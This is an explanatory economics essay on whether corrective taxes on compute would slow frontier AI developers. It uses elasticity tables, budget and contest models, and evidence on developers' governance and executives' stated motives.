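# Do Corrective Taxes Work on AI Developers Driven by Mission, Prestige or Strategic Stakes?

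## What a corrective tax is and how it is meant to change behaviour

A corrective tax makes a harmful activity more expensive, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who suggested in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments charge polluters for the harm they do to others. Taxes on carbon emissions and tobacco are familiar examples. Legislators, economists and some AI companies now discuss taxes on AI, and one aim of such a tax could be to slow the riskiest work.

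The theory assumes a taxpayer who weighs costs against returns and stops when the next step would cost more than it earns. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may not behave this way. Some say they are pursuing a mission, some follow a founder's convictions, and some want prestige or a lead over rivals they consider dangerous. Investors may cover their losses in the hope that one of them will dominate the market. It is unclear whether a corrective tax would slow such companies.

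### The last unit and its cost

Pigou's argument starts from how a firm decides how much to produce. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes a polluter who considers only the direct costs of production and the potential profit. Other people bear further costs, including a lower quality of life for homeowners near the smokestack, higher medical bills and lost business for local tourism. A cost that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in any price is called an externality.

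A firm expands as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs the firm, and stops where the two are equal. Because it ignores the costs to its neighbours, it produces too much. The relevant measure is marginal harm, the harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Deciding whether a steelworks should make one more tonne requires knowing the damage from that tonne, not the steelworks' total damage.

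A corrective tax adds the marginal harm to the firm's own costs. The firm still seeks profit, but its last few units are no longer profitable, so it cuts them without any official needing to know which units they are.

Ronald Coase suggested in 1960 that the neighbours could, in principle, pay the polluter to stop instead. Helbling points out that such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information, and that they are not feasible when the harm falls on the whole world, as it does with greenhouse gases. A catastrophe that began in an AI laboratory would be similar, because its victims could not all negotiate with the developer and some of them would not have been born yet.

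### A developer buying chip-hours

A frontier developer's main input is compute, the computing capacity it uses to train and run its models. Suppose a developer rents 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 per chip-hour. That price is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives contract prices of $2.00 to $2.70 an hour in March 2026 for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By mid-October the actual transaction price was $2.74, against a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

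The developer puts its first chip-hours into whatever it values most, perhaps the training of its next flagship model. Later hours go to smaller experiments and projects that are unlikely to succeed. It stops at 100 million chip-hours because the next hour would be worth slightly less than $2 to it.

Now suppose that every chip-hour also does $0.50 of harm to other people. An hour worth $2.30 to the developer leaves it 30 cents better off and everyone else 50 cents worse off, a net loss of 20 cents. A tax of $0.50 raises the cost of that hour to $2.50, so the developer stops buying it, along with every other hour worth between $2.00 and $2.50. The developer still buys hours worth more than that, such as one worth $4, because their value exceeds the original price and the harm combined.

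How many hours lie between $2.00 and $2.50 depends on the developer. Economists summarise the answer in the price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price rises by one percent. (The change is normally a fall, and the minus sign is left out here.) A tax of $0.50 on a $2 chip-hour raises the price by 25 percent. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, the developer will buy

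100 million × (2.50 ÷ 2.00)^(−*e*)

chip-hours a month. Three values of *e* give very different results:

| Price elasticity | Chip-hours a month | Total spending | Of which tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 million | $200 million | none |
| 0 | 100 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | 89.4 million | $223.6 million | $44.7 million |
| 1 | 80 million | $200 million | $40 million |

At an elasticity of 0, the developer pays a quarter more and buys just as many chip-hours. At 0.5, it buys about a tenth fewer. At 1, which economists call unit-elastic demand, it buys a fifth fewer and its total spending stays the same, like a household that spends a fixed sum on petrol every month whatever the price. Which row best describes a frontier developer depends on what it wants and who funds it.

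These figures assume that the chip owner keeps charging $2. But if the number of chips is fixed in the short run, owners may lower their price rather than leave machines idle. They would then bear part of the tax, and the developer would cut back less than the table shows. Who bears a tax, as opposed to who sends in the payment, is called its incidence.

A developer can respond to a tax in three ways, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes. The developer can do less of the taxed activity, switch to a substitute, or raise its prices, in which case its customers buy less. For a tax on chip-hours, the obvious substitute is a more efficient training method. Faivre and Cen count substitution as a success only if it lowers the overall harm, which a more efficient training method may not do. A developer that learns to build the same dangerous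 model with 80 million chip-hours instead of 100 million cuts its tax bill by a fifth without reducing the danger.

### What it means for the tax to work

People who say a corrective tax works may mean that it changes behaviour, raises money, or leads to the right amount of the activity. A tax can easily do some of these without the others.

The more a corrective tax changes behaviour, the less money it raises. In the table, the government collects the most, $50 million a month, from the developer that ignores the tax. That might please a finance ministry, but a safety regulator would have achieved nothing. Faivre and Cen discuss the common objection that firms will treat the tax as a fee and carry on. They reply that this matters only if the tax is meant to correct behaviour. A government can still use the revenue from a developer that never changes its behaviour to pay for AI oversight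 or to compensate people whom AI makes worse off.

A developer can respond to a corrective tax and still buy too many chip-hours. With a tax of $0.50 an hour, the developer with an elasticity of 1 cuts its purchases to 80 million chip-hours. If the true harm is $3 an hour, the price it faces should be $5, and at that price it would buy only 40 million, so it is still buying twice as much as it should.

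The reverse can happen too. If the unresponsive developer gets more than $2.50 of value from every hour it buys, and the harm really is $0.50, then 100 million hours was the right amount from the start. This conclusion relies on the textbook assumption that what a buyer will pay measures the good that the purchase does. That assumption needs a defence when the buyer's willingness to pay comes from a conviction about the future of humanity, or from an investor's hope of a monopoly.

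### The harm in question and what a government could tax

AI development harms outsiders in many ways. Faivre and Cen discuss higher electricity and water prices near data centres, job losses, misinformation and privacy breaches, among others. The question of slowing frontier developers concerns a narrower harm, the risk that frontier development itself poses to other people. This risk includes the loss of human control over an AI system and severe misuse, such as making a biological weapon. Faivre and Cen treat it as an externality because the developer keeps the gains, while society and future generations bear a small chance of an enormous loss.

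To set a corrective tax, the government has to estimate that risk per unit of whatever it taxes. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion extra chip-hours of frontier training raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. The expected harm is $500 million, or $0.50 per chip-hour, which is the tax in the example above. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the right tax is $5, far more than the chip-hour costs. Nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth, or whether both are badly wrong. Faivre and Cen call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative".

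No meter can record the risk directly, so a government has to tax something measurable that moves with it, which tax lawyers call the tax base. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for using markets to make AI more efficient, mentions electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations. For frontier risk the main candidates are these:

- Compute: a charge on each chip-hour or each computing operation, which covers the training of models as well as their use.
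- Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes: a charge on the use of finished models, which misses the training that produced them.
- Revenue: a share of sales, which weighs little on a developer that trains large models and sells little.
- Profit: a share of what remains after costs, which is nothing in a year without profit.

What to tax depends on the harm. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, objects to taxing compute because the tax falls as models become more efficient. If a model comes to need half as many operations to write 1,000 tokens, the compute tax on those tokens halves, although they replace just as much human work. That is a real defect in a tax meant to recover the revenue lost when AI replaces workers. Faivre and Cen argue that when a harm arises in production and nobody can reverse it, the tax should fall close to production, which for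 frontier models means taxing their development rather than customers' use of them. For a tax aimed at frontier risk, this favours compute, despite its weaknesses as a measure of danger.

### Who would pay

The best-known frontier developers at the end of 2026 are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They differ in who makes decisions and whose money buys the chips, and both differences affect how a company might respond to a tax.

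OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in the article that Twitter's directors would have had to accept an offer so far above the company's worth even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal room to turn down money, which the textbook firm never does. It is unclear how often they would. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

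Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its seven co-founders still control most of the votes. They jointly own a company that holds a single special share, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits. A separate trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects most of the directors. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally has no vote. Investors who dislike how Anthropic spends their money can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic also does not rely on investors alone for money. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. However, The Irish Times (2026) reports in *After Anthropic’s public debut,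 will questions be asked about its unique structure?* that the company is expected to burn through billions in its first years on the stock market.

OpenAI answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of the company and controls its board through a special share. Bracy (2026) complains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole stake. Formal control has failed at OpenAI before. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed heavily for his return, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

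Google and Meta do not need outside backers of this kind because they can pay for AI research from their advertising profits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, also holds most of its shareholder votes, so he can keep a project going for years if he believes in it. xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and depends on Musk's judgment in much the same way.

People disagree about whether the arithmetic of the $2 chip-hour applies to such companies. Some think that developers pursuing a mission or a lead will pay the tax and carry on as before, because someone will always fund them. Others argue that even a developer with no interest in profit has a limited budget, so it will still buy less compute if the price rises. A third group sees no problem with a developer that pays and carries on, provided that the tax covers the full harm and the work is worth that much. A fourth group thinks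 governments should limit the quantity of compute directly, because a price is the wrong tool when nobody can predict how developers will respond to it.

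## The view that developers will pay the tax and carry on

Anyone who expects a developer to pay the tax and carry on is predicting a price elasticity close to 0, which economists call price insensitivity. In the chip-hour example, the monthly bill rises from $200 million to $250 million and the training continues. This can happen even if developers are careful with money, as long as whoever makes the decision values the next flagship model far more than any tax a legislature is likely to pass. A sense of mission, a founder's ambition, or the fear that somebody worse will build such a model first could have that effect.

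### A mission worth more than its revenue

In the spring of 2024 Sam Altman told students at Stanford University that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it stayed on course to create "way more value for society than that" and found a way to pay its bills. People who repeat the remark often leave out those two conditions, which appear in the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). Altman supposed that someone more business-minded at OpenAI was worrying about the spending, "but I kinda don't" (Hetzner, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, 2024). In August 2025 he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres and economists to call it reckless.

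Altman's first condition is about value to society, which is much larger than the value OpenAI could charge for. Suppose a model would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits, and its developer could collect 5 percent of that as profit before the cost of compute. A firm interested only in profit would spend up to $50 billion on the compute to build it. A developer that counts the whole benefit would spend up to $1 trillion, if it could find the money. It could absorb a tax twenty times as large as the profit-seeking firm could before the project stopped looking worthwhile.

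As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has written a commitment of this kind into its legal documents. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must also consider the people its conduct affects. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic judges itself on five goals, none of which is profit: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and backed by law, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity, and sharing the benefits widely. The founders' letter on its share-sale website speaks of bringing cures for major diseases within reach.

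A corrective tax is meant to make a polluter take account of harm it would otherwise ignore. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not ignore the harm AI could do, and has put the probability that it destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But he founded the company on the theory that by building carefully it could lower the overall risk below what it would be without Anthropic, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* explains (Amodei, 2026). Someone who believes this will object to a tax on Anthropic's compute, but will pay it and keep building because he thinks the company's work reduces the danger.

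Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left in 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. A tax would have to clear the same bar to persuade the company to risk falling behind.

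### Founders whom investors cannot outvote

Conviction affects spending only if the person who holds it controls the money, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors on a call in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting.

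At Anthropic, the special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes is unusually durable. Lichtenberg explains that new stock cannot dilute it and that a founder who gave away 98 percent of their ordinary shares would still have a say in how its votes are cast. It lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Its *S-1/A-3*, an amended prospectus from November, in the final weeks before the sale, still gives the founders 50.1 percent. The trust that elects most of the directors is a check on the founders, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

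In most listed companies, a tax that eats into profits also lowers the share price, and unhappy shareholders can replace the directors. At Anthropic they cannot. The founders have some protection from the loss as well, because each has pledged to give away 80 percent of his or her stake. Once they have done so, four-fifths of any fall in its value lands on the recipients. (A founder who cares what a charity could have done with the money will still mind.)

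Investors do have reason to worry about such arrangements. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker, for the danger that a mission's guardians will harm both the investors and the mission (reported in Fortune, 2026).

The case of *Musk v. OpenAI* produced evidence about some founders' motives. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused Altman and others of betraying its charitable purpose. In a May 2015 email in the court record, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In private notes from 2017, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, worried about the mission and also asked what would make him a billionaire. Former board members testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune.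 The jury ruled against Musk's legal claims on 18 May 2026, but its verdict did not settle what motivated the founders. The documents suggest that the desires to do good, to beat Google and to get rich coexisted in a very small group, but a tax acts directly only on the last of these.

Prestige on its own supports the view less well than one might expect. In a standard model of contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two developers each value coming first at $40 billion, and effort means chip-hours. With a prize worth *V* and a price of *p* per chip-hour, each does best by buying

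*V* ÷ (4*p*)

chip-hours. At $2 that is 5 billion hours each, at a cost of $10 billion. If a tax raises the price to $2.50, each buys 4 billion hours and still spends $10 billion. Demand is unit-elastic, so the tax cuts compute by a fifth even though neither developer cares about profit. The reason is that each rival wants to be ahead of the other, and can be just as far ahead with less compute if the other has cut back too. Price insensitivity needs something else, such as a goal that takes a fixed amount of compute to reach, or a rival whom the tax does not touch.

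### A rival who will get there anyway

Amodei fears a rival of that sort. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building powerful AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also calls building too fast reckless. In the November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

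Anthropic's policies have moved the same way. In 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company reasoned that pausing alone would leave frontier development to the developers with the weakest protections.

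The share-sale filing adds a commercial version of the argument. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI systems build better AI systems, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will voluntarily admit outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Influence over other companies gives Amodei a further reason to stay in front. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its mission. Amodei's reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company setting the example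 is at the frontier. If he is right, a developer that cuts its compute in response to a tax loses both its lead and its influence over other developers' safety.

Developers may carry on racing even if they dislike the race. The leaders of several other large AI companies supported Amodei's September call to slow down (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*; White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Many of them would apparently accept a slower pace if everyone kept to it. A tax does not assure them of this, because each developer can pay and carry on, and can expect the others to do the same. An American tax would also not apply to Chinese developers.

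### Why a tax might do nothing until it stops the project

If a developer needs a fixed amount of compute to reach its goal, the smooth response in the earlier table disappears. Suppose it values reaching the goal at $100 billion and needs 5 billion chip-hours to get there. Half as many hours would get it nothing, and it has no use for extra ones. It will go ahead as long as the bill is less than the goal is worth, so the highest price it will pay is

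$100 billion ÷ 5 billion chip-hours = $20 per chip-hour.

The table shows what happens as a tax raises the price from $2.

| Price per chip-hour | Of which tax | Chip-hours bought | Total bill | Value left after the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | none | 5 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | 5 billion | $12.5 billion | $87.5 billion |
| $10 | $8 | 5 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
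| $19 | $17 | 5 billion | $95 billion | $5 billion |
| $21 | $19 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

A tax of $17 an hour, eight and a half times the original price, does not reduce chip use at all, while a tax of $19 removes all 5 billion chip-hours. Because the tax has no effect until it passes $18, a government that tried $0.50, then $2, then $8 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that taxes do not work on AI developers. It could not know the threshold in advance, because the threshold depends on the developer's private judgment of what the goal is worth.

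The threshold can also change, sometimes in the developer's favour. If its researchers find a way to reach the goal with 2.5 billion chip-hours, the threshold doubles to $40. Money already spent has a stronger effect, so a tax that would have prevented the project at the start may be far too low to stop it near the end. Suppose the tax arrives when the developer has used 4 billion of its 5 billion hours. It needs only one billion more to reach a goal worth $100 billion, so it will pay up to $100 an hour to finish.

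Fear of a rival also changes the threshold. The $100 billion might consist of $50 billion for the developer's own success and $50 billion for avoiding a hostile rival's success. If the developer expects the rival to carry on despite the tax, both parts count and the threshold is $20. If it expects the same tax to stop the rival, only its own success is at stake and the threshold falls to $10. At any price between $10 and $20, the developer's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. This is one reason a tax that reaches every serious competitor could be much more effective than the same tax in one country.

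Developers buy compute for many purposes, most of which are easier to cut back than a single all-or-nothing project. Someone who thinks developers are insensitive to price can still reasonably argue that a tax would do little to reduce risk, because developers would cut minor experiments first and the flagship model last. If the danger lies mainly in the flagship, total compute could fall by a tenth with almost no reduction in risk. But the experiments also matter for safety, because some of them produce the methods behind later flagships. Cutting them could slow progress a year or two later, even if the current training run finishes on time.

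### Mowshowitz's doubts about an AI tax

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, doubted that a modest tax would achieve much. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, he responded to a proposal for a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model. His most general objection was that the price of compute was falling so fast that the tax would at best cause a short delay, unless it made up most of the cost of each use.

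In the $2 chip-hour example, if better chips cut the price of the same computation to $1, a $0.50 tax raises it to $1.50, which is still less than the developer paid before the tax. Compute costs more than it would without the tax, and that is the comparison that measures the tax's effect, but nobody would see developers doing less than before. Chip prices do not always fall, as the H100's recent rental prices show. Even when they don't, a fixed hourly tax weakens whenever newer chips do more work in an hour.

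He also thought a tax on use might make things worse. A fixed charge per request raises the price of a cheap request to a small model by a larger proportion than that of an expensive request to a powerful one. Developers would have a reason to train the most powerful model possible, so that each request was worth the charge. He did not expect a small tax to change much where similar AI systems compete closely.

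Mowshowitz did not reject all taxes, however. He preferred a tax on training runs, ideally one that rises faster than the size of the run, because he saw the greatest danger in large-scale training. In the threshold example, such a tax could charge $0.50 an hour for small runs and more than $18 an hour for a run of 5 billion hours. His objection to small taxes is therefore close to the threshold calculation, since he thought the rates under discussion were too low to matter. That leaves open whether a developer would pay the tax however high the rate.

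### Whether to believe what the executives say

An obvious objection to all these statements is that they cost nothing to make and bring in staff and money. A chief executive who tells Stanford students that he doesn't worry about spending may also be recruiting them. One who tells investors that underinvesting is the greater risk is defending a budget they might question. Amodei writes in the November essay that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He means this as evidence that good behaviour spreads, but it also shows that a reputation for good behaviour is very valuable when researchers are scarce.

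*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Anthropic's employees also have different motives. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company of true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) and people hoping to profit from the share sale.

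Former employees who left with complaints are better witnesses to the company's sincerity, since they have little reason to flatter it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, but he insisted that their fear of catastrophe was real and "not a marketing stunt". Zarkesh, who doubts that Anthropic has done more good than harm, still calls its founding premise sincere.

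Sacrifices are harder to fake than statements. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose other customers over the dispute. Amodei's reply to Calvin gives other examples, including the delayed release of a powerful model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

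These episodes are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its mission. They are weaker evidence that it would pay any price for compute, because most of them concern whom it sells to and when. One even suggests otherwise: according to Zarkesh, Anthropic has delayed its next frontier training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. Its sense of mission can therefore lead it to do less frontier training, but the episode doesn't show whether a higher price would have the same effect.

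The remarks by Pichai and Zuckerberg have a different weakness as evidence, because an ordinary profit-seeking firm could have made them. If the market for advanced AI may be worth trillions of dollars, a firm needs no special motive to think that missing it is a worse mistake than buying too many chips. This weakens the claim that unusual motives make these companies different, but not the prediction that they will pay, since a company expecting $100 billion in profit has the same $20 threshold as one that values its mission at $100 billion. If the profits stopped looking likely, the profit-seeking company would drop out, while the mission-driven one would look for someone else to pay.

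Even bold executives assume that somebody will pay. Altman was indifferent to cost only as long as the bills could be paid. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought compute for a level of revenue that arrived a year late. At $19 an hour, the developer in the example wants all 5 billion chip-hours just as much as before, but it needs $95 billion to buy them instead of $10 billion.

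## The view that a tax still cuts what developers can buy

A charity that buys mosquito nets does not aim at profit, but it protects fewer children when nets cost more. With $1 million it can buy 500,000 nets at $2 each but only 400,000 at $2.50, however committed it is to its work. Economists who expect a compute tax to slow mission-driven developers reason in the same way. A developer with no interest in profit still has to choose between uses of its money, so it still responds to prices.

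How much a tax cuts a developer's purchases depends on the developer's goal, and can be calculated for each goal with simple algebra. Let *x* be the number of chip-hours a developer buys, *c* the pre-tax price of a chip-hour, and *t* the tax per chip-hour.

### A mission that makes chip-hours more valuable

Each further chip-hour is worth a little less to a developer than the last, and economists often write the value of one more hour as

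*A* × *x*^(−1/*e*),

where *A* measures how much the developer wants compute in general and *e* is its price elasticity. The developer stops buying when this value has fallen to *c* + *t*, which gives

*x* = (*A* ÷ (*c* + *t*))^*e*.

A sense of mission raises *A*, and so raises *x*, but it doesn't change *e*. Suppose the developer in the chip-hour example seeks only profit and has an elasticity of 0.5, so that a $0.50 tax cuts its purchases from 100 million hours a month to 89.4 million. If a mission makes every hour four times as valuable to a second developer, that developer buys 200 million hours before the tax and 178.9 million after it. Both reduce their purchases by 11 percent, which is twice as many hours for the developer with the mission.

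This result depends on the mission multiplying the value of every chip-hour by the same factor. If the mission instead adds a fixed amount to each hour's commercial value, say $1 of benefit to society, the developer buys as if chip-hours cost $1 rather than $2. A $0.50 tax then raises that effective price by half, and the developer's purchases fall by 18 percent, more than the profit-seeking firm's. If the mission adds all its value to a single indispensable training run, the developer protects that run until the tax is high enough to make it abandon the goal.

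A developer with a very strong mission can still be sensitive to price. Its sensitivity depends on how much the mission adds to the value of its least valuable hours, because it would cut those first under a tax.

### A developer that spends everything it has

Some developers may want compute so badly that they spend every available dollar on it. If the budget is *B*, they buy

*x* = *B* ÷ (*c* + *t*).

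A developer that spends its whole budget of $10 billion on computing can buy 5 billion chip-hours at $2 each. A tax of $0.50 per chip-hour cuts that by 20 percent, to 4 billion, and $2 billion of the budget goes to the government. Believing more strongly in the mission would not let the developer buy more, because it has no money left.

This view depends on a hard budget constraint, a spending limit that nobody will lift when costs rise. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that, under such a limit, even consumers who choose at random buy less on average of a good whose price rises. In his model, as Peck (2006) explains in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, every combination of goods that they can afford is equally likely. With two goods, the average purchase of each is a third of what the whole budget could buy. A developer choosing this way with $10 billion would buy an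 average of 1.67 billion chip-hours at $2 each and 1.33 billion at $2.50, a fifth less, even though it ignores the price.

But Becker's argument works only where the constraint directly limits what people can choose, as Econlib points out. It does not apply to a developer that can get more money whenever it asks.

Real developers also pay staff, and when compute becomes more expensive they might hire more researchers and run fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared each company's research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change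 in compute per employee when that relative price changes by one percent.

Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which would mean that one can easily replace the other. Their second model accounts for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow. Its estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more researchers would not help without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right.

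For a developer with a fixed budget, the disagreement matters less than one might expect. Suppose it has $12.5 billion and spends $10 billion on 5 billion chip-hours and the rest on staff. After a tax of $0.50 per chip-hour, it would buy 4.17 billion hours (17 percent fewer) if it could not substitute staff for compute, and 3.69 billion (26 percent fewer) if the elasticity of substitution were 2.58. But the data behind the estimates are thin. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Compute also became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so their data are weak evidence of what these companies do when it becomes more expensive.

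### When funders repay part of the tax

A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that owners, investors or governments raise when costs rise. Suppose funders repay a share *s* of the developer's tax bill. The developer then pays only the remaining part of the tax from its own budget, and buys

*x* = *B* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *s*)*t*).

Without a tax, a developer with a budget of $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours. If funders repay half of a tax of $0.50 an hour, each chip-hour costs the developer $2.25 of its own money and it buys 4.44 billion, a cut of 11 percent. If they repay all of it, the developer still buys 5 billion. The table compares this tax with one of $8 an hour for the same developer.

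| Share of the tax repaid | Chip-hours, $0.50 tax | Funders pay | Chip-hours, $8 tax | Funders pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 billion | nothing | 1.00 billion | nothing |
| Half | 4.44 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.67 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Nine-tenths | 4.88 billion | $2.2 billion | 3.57 billion | $25.7 billion |
| All | 5.00 billion | $2.5 billion | 5.00 billion | $40 billion |

At the lower rate, funders can cancel the effect of the tax for $2.5 billion, a quarter of the developer's original budget. At the higher rate, this would cost them $40 billion, and if they covered only nine-tenths of the tax, the developer would still cut its compute by 29 percent. The prediction that no tax will ever work therefore assumes that funders will pay without limit, which can be checked against the companies' fundraising.

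A rescue that repays the tax on each chip-hour restores the old price, so the developer has no reason to change what it buys. An unconditional gift leaves the taxed price in place. Suppose the developer with $12.5 billion for compute and staff receives an extra $2.5 billion, exactly enough to go on as before. Chip-hours still cost $2.50 each, so researchers are cheaper relative to compute than they were before the tax. If the developer can substitute researchers for compute as easily as Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate implies, it will still buy 11 percent fewer chip-hours than before the tax, but if it cannot substitute at all, it will buy the original 5 billion.

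### Racing for first place

A developer that cares only about rank might seem the least likely to cut back, but in Tullock's contest a tax that raises the price by a quarter cuts both rivals' compute by a fifth, even if they have unlimited credit. Suppose the prize is worth *V* and a chip-hour costs *p*, including tax. If the rival buys *y* hours, a developer that buys *x* expects to gain

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *p* × *x*.

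It stops where one more hour adds as much to the expected prize as it costs:

*V* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = *p*.

Identical developers buy the same amount, so *y* equals *x*. The left side then becomes *V* ÷ (4*x*), which gives *x* = *V* ÷ (4*p*). Whatever the price, each developer spends *V* ÷ 4 and has an even chance of winning.

The size of the cut depends on how costs rise with effort. In the classic contest, where each unit of effort costs the same, total spending is a fixed fraction of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* finds that this fraction depends on the prize if costs rise with the square of effort. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), which covers races such as swimming, effort is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost. Under that formula, a 25 percent rise in all costs would cut effort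 by 11 percent.

In this model, a developer still buys less when it is taxed and its rival is not, but it also becomes less likely to win. If the prize is worth $40 billion and only one developer pays the $0.50 tax, that developer cuts its purchases from 5 billion chip-hours to 3.95 billion, a slightly larger cut than if both paid. The untaxed rival buys 4.94 billion, almost as many as before. The taxed developer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 percent, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against the tax or move its training abroad.

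*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Only the gaps between their arrival dates affect their odds of winning, so if all three arrive a month later, each still has one chance in three. In an illustrative scenario, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way and the risk falls much less.

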